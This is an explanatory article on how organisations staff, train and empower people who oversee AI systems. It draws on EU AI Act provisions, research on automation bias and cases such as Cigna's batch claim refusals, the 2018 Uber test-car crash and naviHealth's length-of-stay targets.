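# Organisational culture and leadership in the human oversight of AI deployments

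## What human oversight asks of an organisation

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risk of harm. A growing body of law and guidance calls for it, and hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI in their own work (European law calls them deployers) often assign staff to act as overseers. Whether overseers can do the job depends partly on their skill and the software, and partly on their managers, who decide how much time a check may take and how to treat someone who stops the work and turns out to be wrong.

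A hospital might use AI to look for bleeding in the brain. The software analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the same scan and writes the report. If the software gives a low probability for a scan that shows a faint bleed, the radiologist has to notice the bleed despite the reassuring score and judge that the mismatch puts the patient at risk. The radiologist then has to override the software, which means rejecting or changing a single output. This requires permission to depart from the score, a few minutes to write a different report, and colleagues who will act on it. If the software has missed similar bleeds three times that month, correcting one report is not enough. Somebody has to collect the misses, see the pattern and have the authority to restrict the tool or take it out of use.

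### The task and the oversight of the task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This general framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. The paper illustrates it with a radiology case.

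The most important word in this definition for a manager is "deliberate". On this account, an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. If a clinician happens to catch an error, the patient benefits, but the hospital cannot count that as oversight.

The framework separates two layers. The task layer includes the work of finding the haemorrhage, the software that helps, the clinicians who use it, and the protocols they work under. The oversight layer includes the work of monitoring the task layer. In the hospital, it might include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a gradual decline in the system's accuracy), software that records diagnoses for audit, and the hours set aside for review. One person can fill several roles. The radiologist at the screen uses the tool when reading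 a scan and oversees it when correcting its output.

Oversight also runs at different speeds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines results gathered over days or weeks and can lead to retraining the system or redesigning the task. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. All three follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. A radiologist completes this loop when changing one patient's report, as does a governance committee when it limits an AI tool to certain patient groups.

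According to Gaube and colleagues, whether human oversight works depends on human, technical and organisational factors. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skill and motivation. Technical factors include the model's reliability and the design of the screens and warnings. Organisational factors cover time, resources and a clear division of responsibility, and failures here can undo good work on the other two. They give the example of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. They also applied their framework to a hiring system that had two formal overseers, and writing down the overseers' duties exposed a risk that each would leave problems to the other.

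### Four conditions an overseer has to meet

Assigning someone to oversee an AI system does not ensure that they can do it effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from what it takes to avert a risk, and an overseer is effective only if all four hold to a degree that suits the setting. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know that the risk is imminent and which action would reduce it (epistemic access), be able to carry out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

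Causal power takes different forms in different jobs. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Managers give overseers causal power by granting them access to the controls and making sure their decisions take effect in the workflow. They remove it when they leave only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does, as when a radiologist's corrected report sits unread in a queue.

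To gain epistemic access, an overseer needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would cause. Managers can appoint people who know the underlying work, let them practise on cases where the system errs, and give them enough time to examine each case. They can also change the order of the work, for example by having radiologists read a scan before they see the system's score, so that they have their own view to compare with it. Radiologists who see the score first tend to notice whatever agrees with it. Buying software that explains its outputs is less certain to help, since Gaube and colleagues report that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. If a manager cuts the time per scan to a few seconds, radiologists lose epistemic access whatever the software displays.

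Much of an overseer's self-control depends on how their work is organised. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect. Managers can help by providing tolerable shifts, some variety in the work and feedback on how past decisions turned out, and by avoiding long stretches of passive watching.

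Fitting intentions are probably the condition that managers most easily damage without meaning to. An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk while giving fair weight to the interests of users and others. A human resources manager, for example, may have to both invite the strongest candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the organisation has given the manager conflicting duties. Similarly, overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they fear they could not justify changing it. But having to explain their decisions can also make people more attentive, so Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance to fitting intentions.

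Sterz and colleagues' account also helps to separate formal authority from usable authority. Formal authority is the power that a job description or policy grants to override or pause a system. (A pause temporarily halts a system's use, rollout or development while someone examines a concern.) Usable authority is the part of that power that a person can exercise without expecting to be punished or ignored. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. In their sense, an overseer whose decisions everyone ignores lacks causal power, while one who expects a reprimand has causal power but is less willing to use it. A manager who tests only the controls will not detect this reluctance.

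The argument also bears on blame. Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition on which a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against reading it as a legal standard. A hospital that gives a radiologist too little time to see the bleed and then blames the radiologist for missing it is blaming someone who did not meet these conditions. The work is conceptual, and although it draws on psychology to link particular working conditions to particular failures, it leaves many of those links for empirical research to confirm.

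### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The text does not define authority, so a policy that grants the power to override might satisfy a literal reader even where nobody dares to use that power. A stricter reader could argue that such a policy does not provide the necessary "support".

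Authority to reject an output is worth little if the software offers no way to reject it. That part falls to the provider, the company that supplies the system, under Article 14. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
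- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider builds some of these measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. Working from a near-final version of the Act, Sterz and colleagues matched understanding and interpretation with epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop with causal power and self-control. They found little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, because the Act deals with actions, not motives. An organisation could therefore meet most of the listed requirements and still have overseers who are reluctant to object.

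Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. In the version in the Official Journal, the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26 apply in two steps:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
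|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates. Going by *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the law firm Osborne Clarke, a CT tool that is a safety component of a medical device would fall in the later group. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit the requirements of Article 14 for some regulated products where product law already gives equal protection, but this power does not cover Article 26.

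### Why an overseer with authority may still say nothing

Research on organisational safety has terms for what the statute leaves out. Safety culture is the set of shared norms and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk. In a radiology department with a strong safety culture, people routinely bring the AI tool's misses to the weekly meeting, and newcomers pick up the habit. Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. It is what staff say in surveys that their managers reward and expect when safety conflicts with output. If most of a department's staff say that its head would rather see an empty queue than a careful reading, the climate is poor, regardless of the department's written policy.

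Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors, ask questions and object without being punished or humiliated. A junior radiologist relies on it when she tells a full room that she accepted a wrong score the night before, and expects help working out why. Voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, as when a radiologist writes to the clinical safety officer about three missed bleeds. Silence means having a concern and withholding it, as when the radiologist corrects all three reports but tells nobody about the pattern.

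Silence is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. A radiologist shows automation bias if, after seeing two hundred correct scores in a row, she glances at the next one and signs the report. Sterz and colleagues, borrowing from earlier research, describe people using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reliable systems make automation bias more likely, because it is rational to turn to other work when the machine is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called learned carelessness.

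When an AI system errs and nobody overrides it, the records may not show whether the overseer noticed the error and kept quiet or never noticed it. Reassurance that objections are welcome may help an overseer who kept quiet, but it does little for one who saw nothing to object to. A manager therefore needs to know whether a low override rate reflects a good system, frightened staff or unnoticed errors.

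### The objection that oversight rules make things worse

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight protects anyone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Green compared the role these policies give people with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that most of the evidence goes against the policies. People defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

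Green's second and more damaging criticism is that if overseers cannot catch the errors, a rule requiring an overseer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. His example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, on condition that the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds the reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and serves no purpose if it may not change any.

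Green argues that oversight rules also move blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the people who had used the system, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and Green argues that it was the chief and the companies who had given it to officers. He thinks such rules would make leaders less accountable even if overseers caught most errors.

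One of the loopholes he describes looks narrower under the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 keep a high-risk system in that class even if a person takes part in its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A company therefore cannot escape the other high-risk obligations by adding a human reviewer, although the rule does not stop it from blaming that reviewer later.

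The better reply to Green is that oversight must itself be shown to work, and he largely agrees. He wants public agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before adopting it. He also leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which people did catch automated systems' errors, and warn against abandoning oversight before anyone has worked out when it is effective. Green defines human oversight as a person judging a single prediction as it arrives, and his evidence concerns that task, so it is less relevant to a safety officer reviewing a month of results. His case against assuming that oversight works is strong, but it is weaker against oversight that someone has checked, for instance by planting known errors among the outputs. Such checks are difficult too,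 and Gaube and colleagues note that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into criteria that an assessor can measure.

Some failures would persist even in a department where everyone felt free to object. Even a rested and confident radiologist will miss a bleed that the human eye cannot see on the scan. Unfair treatment of a group may show only across many decisions, so an overseer looking at one case could not detect it. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems act on each other's outputs, and that limits on what the systems can do may have to be in place before deployment. They also describe how clinicians who rely on the tool get less practice at reading scans unaided and gradually lose some of the expertise they need to correct it. Green argues that a system so poor that its users trust it only with frequent overrides should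 be improved or, failing that, no longer used.

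## Matching time, staffing and training to the oversight duty

A manager can work out how much time an oversight duty needs before assigning anyone to it. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires competent, trained and supported overseers, but leaves each deployer to decide how many to assign and how much time to give them for each check. Both depend on which errors the overseers have to catch, since some are obvious from the output and others take several minutes with the underlying records to find.

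### From a list of errors to a number of reviewers

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system that reads medical claims, summarises each one and recommends paying or refusing it. The manager first lists the failures a reviewer must catch, then writes down for each one the evidence that would reveal it, the minutes a proper check takes and the skill the check needs.

| Failure to catch | Evidence that reveals it | Minutes per output | Skill needed |
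|---|---|---|---|
| The summary has the wrong patient, body part or illness | The original medical record, beside the summary | 1 | Accurate reading of medical records |
| The system has misapplied a coverage rule | The current policy text | 2 | Knowledge of the insurer's rules |
| The system has overlooked a reason for the treatment | The doctor's notes and test results | 3 | Clinical training in the relevant field |
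| The system refuses one group of patients too often | Several months of decisions, broken down by group | None: a single output cannot show it | Statistics |

The first three checks take six minutes per output. The fourth needs an analyst, whose time the insurer has to budget separately.

The system produces 1,200 recommendations a day. Reviewing them all at six minutes each takes 120 hours. A reviewer might have 5.5 usable hours in a shift after breaks, meetings and messages, so the insurer needs about 22 reviewers. If it has assigned four, they have 22 hours between them, or 1.1 minutes per recommendation, which is about enough time to confirm that the summary describes the right patient.

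Even 22 is probably too few, because disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing with it. If reviewers override 5 per cent of the recommendations and each override takes another 15 minutes to write up, the insurer needs 15 more hours a day, or 25 reviewers in total, plus cover for leave and sickness. If the insurer plans only for the time it takes to agree, reviewers fall behind schedule with every override.

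The whole calculation depends on the six-minute figure. The manager can estimate it by giving experienced reviewers a set of past cases, some with known errors, and timing how long they take to find the errors. The average time current staff spend is a worse guide, because it will be too low if they are already rushing.

### The choices when there are too few reviewers

With four reviewers and six-minute checks, the insurer can properly review 220 outputs a day, or about 18 per cent. It could hire 18 more people to review the rest. If their salaries would exceed what the system saves, the savings depended on leaving out the checks.

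The insurer could review a sample instead. Suppose 1 per cent of the recommendations, or 12 a day, are wrong. A random sample of 220 would contain about two of those, so roughly ten would go out with no review. But the sample would have about a nine in ten chance of including at least one error. Over a few weeks, daily samples would show how often the system errs and in what way. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to monitor the system, but it does little to protect individual patients. Reviewers protect more patients if they concentrate on the claims where an error is most likely or would do most harm, such as refusals of cancer treatment, and keep some random checks to catch errors nobody predicted.

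A little evidence suggests that overseers prefer to check selectively. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a dozen psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline cases, or for answers where they understood the system's weaknesses. Some also favoured answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so if a manager leaves the choice to hurried reviewers, the riskiest cases may go unchecked. The workshops were designed to learn what overseers want from their software, so they give only a hint about which approach catches more errors.

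Limiting what the system is used for is often cheaper than hiring more reviewers. The insurer could let the system approve claims by itself and send reviewers only the ones it wants to refuse. If there are no more than 220 of those a day, reviewers will have six minutes for each. The system would wrongly approve some claims, which would cost the insurer money, but no patient would lose cover because of an unchecked error.

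If none of this is acceptable, the insurer can stop calling the process "review", tell patients and regulators that the system decides, and offer other protections such as a quick appeal. This is at least honest, and it stops people relying on a check that does not happen. But it may be illegal, because many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

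### Claims reviews at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors review claims before refusing them, but its process gave them almost no time. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which flags claims where the test or treatment does not match a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that one doctor refused 121,000.

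At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Cigna allowed its doctors four minutes to approve expensive treatment in advance, a different and usually harder decision. At that rate, the same refusals would have taken 20,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors. For small claims, a full review could cost more than paying the bill.

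Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. In its published reply, it describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost procedures, after treatment, and pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also maintains that its medical directors review the claims where the codes do not match, but the reply does not include how long they spend.

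The question here is what a doctor's signature adds to the software's decision, so it matters little whether PxDx counts as AI. If the doctor sees only that two codes do not match, the signature adds nothing. Cigna could fairly argue that a simple rule about cheap tests needs no doctor, but that is an argument for changing the legal requirement.

One of the refused claims shows that time is not always enough. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so a company that measures its error rate by counting successful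 appeals will miss most of its errors.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). The court has not yet decided whether the patients can sue as a class. In a joint stipulation filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 24 August 2026, both sides said they had mostly finished exchanging documents and that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. They asked the court to give Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose class certification. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

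Cigna's more complex cases show how hard it is to agree on how long a review should take. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examined the company's monthly spreadsheets, which listed a "handle time" of four minutes for most advance approvals and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna described these figures as the average time its doctors took. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, understood them as maximums and said colleagues told her they could not do the cases well in four minutes. She also said some of them were approving refusals without reading them. If so, their speed would have lowered the average for everyone else.

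Day was checking recommendations from nurses, but the errors she described could as easily come from software. In one file, the nurse listed a newborn's mother as the patient. In another, the nurse recommended refusing a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. Such recommendations can look reasonable, and only someone who opens the medical record will find the mistake. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough, independent reviews. Day said that when she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, nobody would tell them. Without that figure or some other measure of accuracy, neither side could show whether four minutes was enough.

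### The Uber crash and the limits of watching

Some oversight duties have no separate outputs to count. When the job is to watch a self-driving car, for example, staffing depends on how long a person can stay attentive.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an experimental automated system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit. The NTSB concluded that an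 attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put an operator in each test car to watch the road and a second person to record how the self-driving system behaved. Uber then removed the second person and had the operator do the recording on a tablet. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which left the operator as almost the only protection against the system's mistakes.

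Uber banned operators from using phones while driving and had cameras that filmed them, but its managers rarely watched the recordings to check whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk that people stop paying attention when automation nearly always works, and that removing the second operator made its weak supervision worse. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed equipment to detect inattention as it happened.

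It is less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag and to follow a wrong instruction from it. A second person adds little if both people assume that the machine is working. But Uber's second operator had a separate job, which left the driver free to watch the road, and it is harder to look at a phone for minutes at a time with a colleague in the next seat. A manager who adds a second overseer should therefore decide what each of them will do.

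The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The test unit had no safety division or formal safety management system. The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. This is close to the downward shift of blame that Green criticises, but she had broken a clear rule, and Uber could have discovered this from its own recordings.

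### What training changes

Uber's operators had been trained and knew that the system could fail. Experiments suggest that knowing about failures has less effect than experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Some trainees were only told that the software might be wrong, while others practised with it as it gave wrong diagnoses. When both groups later worked with the software, those who had experienced its failures checked its advice against more of the available information. They still did not check everything they should have, and some participants in the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

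The earlier flight-simulation experiment found a similar limit. Participants whom Skitka and colleagues taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation, but they were no better at noticing problems it had not flagged. An overseer who has learned to distrust warnings still has no prompt to look when there is no warning. This matters for AI systems that summarise documents, because the reader cannot see what a summary has left out. For such omissions, training probably helps less than a procedure that requires the overseer to check the original record every time.

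Both experiments were small and used automation much simpler than current AI. They provide some evidence that practice on a system's real errors makes people check more, but they don't show how long the effect lasts when the system then works well for months.

Professional experience is not a substitute either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from a discriminatory AI system and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

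In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they prioritised their company's interests and wanted guidance on when to override the system. This suggests that the overseers lacked a standard for judging a recommendation unfair and did not know whether their employer wanted them to apply one. A course on how AI works would not address either problem. The overseers may also have been unable to see the discrimination in individual decisions, which would call for the analyst in the fourth row of the insurer's table.

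Some trainers work on judgement more directly. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes pilots with a company, a group of researchers and a university class. Working alone, participants considered an AI application and wrote down the risk that worried them most. They then listened to each other's answers without commenting. Such an exercise might help a team agree on what counts as unfair, but it does not give anyone practice in finding an unfair decision among several hundred ordinary ones.

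### What the AI Act's literacy article requires

Employers often encounter training requirements through Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy. It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whereas Article 26(2) covers only high-risk ones. Article 4 used to oblige organisations to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the European Union weakened it in the July 2026 revision. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and the setting in which they use the system. They do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Legislators justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms. The new wording has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy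 Alert.

A deployer could probably comply with Article 4 by giving overseers a general online course, but it could also use the requirement to train them for their particular duty. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A general course would teach a claims reviewer that AI systems make mistakes and can discriminate, but not that this system confuses mothers with newborns, which document would reveal the error, or how to change the decision. The manager's table of failures is a better syllabus. Trainees can work through past claims that contain each kind of error, with the software and time they will have on the job. If they cannot find the errors in that time, the duty needs more time or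 different people.

Once Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act applies, it will separately require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained. Until then, a deployer in the EU can meet the Act's AI literacy rule and still have overseers who are unprepared for their work.

### Keeping the skill to check

The loss of skill that Gaube and colleagues describe may happen quickly, even among experts. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4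 per cent of the later ones. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall. But a drop of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously.

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them, and randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code, which is what someone overseeing AI-written code has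 to do. Those with the assistant finished only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment covered a single short task, so it does not show how the two groups would compare after a year. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who only had it write the code.

An obvious precaution is to have overseers do some of the work without the AI. Neither study tested how much unaided practice would preserve their skill, so any figure is a guess. The extra staffing needed is easier to estimate. If each reviewer at the illustrative insurer spent half an hour a day deciding claims before seeing the system's recommendation, usable review time would fall from 5.5 hours to 5, and the insurer would need 24 reviewers instead of 22. The insurer would also get a daily set of independent decisions to compare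 with the system's recommendations.

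## Giving overseers authority they can use

A claims reviewer with the time, the medical record and the right training may still wonder whether disagreeing with the AI system is worth the trouble. The insurer's policy gives reviewers formal authority to override the system, but whether they can use it depends largely on how managers respond to overrides.

Suppose a reviewer is 70 per cent sure that the system is wrong to refuse a claim. Overriding the refusal is better for the patient. But suppose managers examine every override and discover a wrongful refusal only when the patient appeals, which Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to do. A reviewer who overrides then has a 30 per cent chance of being found to have made a mistake, compared with 3.5 per cent (70 per cent times 5 per cent) for one who lets the refusal stand. The safest course for the reviewer is to agree with a recommendation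 that is probably wrong, even though nobody has forbidden overrides.

### How a written power becomes unusable

Output targets discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI whenever disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer who is expected to check one output every six minutes falls two and a half outputs behind if an override takes 15 minutes to write up.

Extra paperwork also creates a record that a manager can later criticise, whereas accepting a recommendation with one click leaves no reasoning to criticise.

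If a supervisor has to approve each override, the overseer can only ask for a change. In 2023 National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses. About a quarter said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17 per cent said they could override it, 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent said they could not override it at all. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the problem is, but it does show how much formal authority can vary within one profession.

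Managers can also discourage overseers from using their authority by counting how often they override the AI. Managers have good reasons to collect this figure, although it is hard to interpret. Staff who know their overrides are being counted may conclude that there is a right number and that theirs is too high.

### Two earlier cases from public services

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, worked under several of these pressures. Since 2016 the county has used a tool that scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, by the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Screeners recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors decide. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, which only a supervisor can override.

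Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed a small group of these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The county had told them the score was only one source of information, but some felt pressure not to disagree with it too often and believed managers were watching how often they did. They also had substantive reasons to disagree. The score came from administrative records and did not reflect what the caller had just told them. It predicted events up to two years away, while the screeners were trying to judge whether a child was safe now.

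From 2014, clerks in Polish job centres entered an unemployed person's answers into a computer, which assigned the person to one of three profiles that determined what help the office could offer. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Clerks had little time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the computer's result was objective. Of these, only the fear of repercussions strictly concerns whether clerks could use their authority.

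Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government ended it the following year. Both studies describe practices from several years ago and systems much simpler than current AI. But the pressures they describe came from management, and a better model would not remove them.

### Who gets the blame

Overseers also have to consider how outsiders will judge them. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Fifty per cent sided with the patient when the AI system had also missed the bleed, compared with 73 per cent when the system had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Some of this difference is fair, because the second radiologist had been warned.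 But a radiologist who knows these figures has a reason to go along with the software even when it looks wrong. The participants responded to a written scenario, and a real trial might turn out differently.

After a serious accident, an overseer who went along with the system may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that operators with little control over an automated system absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because their only indicator for the valve was a light that showed the command sent to it, not its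 actual position. Early accounts nonetheless centred on operator error. Prosecutors charged the Uber operator but not the company, which fits part of this pattern. Elish uses a few well-known accidents to explain how such blame arises, so her argument doesn't establish how often it does.

Overseers can face blame for disagreeing with the system in routine work, and for having agreed with it if a disaster follows. Employers can reduce both risks by promising to judge each decision in light of the time and information the overseer had, and by applying the same standard whether or not the overseer followed the system.

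### The length-of-stay target at naviHealth

An employer can also set a target for how closely overseers agree with the system. naviHealth manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for American insurers. Its nH Predict software compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought the company in 2020.

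In November 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described internal documents that set goals for naviHealth's care coordinators, the staff who follow patients through rehabilitation. In 2022, coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the software projected, and in 2023 the goal became less than 1 per cent. naviHealth calculated the figure across all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay for 101.

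That left very little room for clinical judgement. One coordinator had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties for whom the software estimated 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days and the target would allow fewer than five extra days, so one patient who needed another week would put the coordinator over. The 2023 figure also included patients who soon returned to hospital, which lowered the total, so a relapse could help a coordinator meet the target.

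Three former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. They said the company turned down most of their requests for longer stays, and that managers wanted to know what had gone wrong when patients appealed. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload, and the company had put her on an improvement plan before firing her. The other two spoke anonymously. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence about sanctions comes from three people's accounts.

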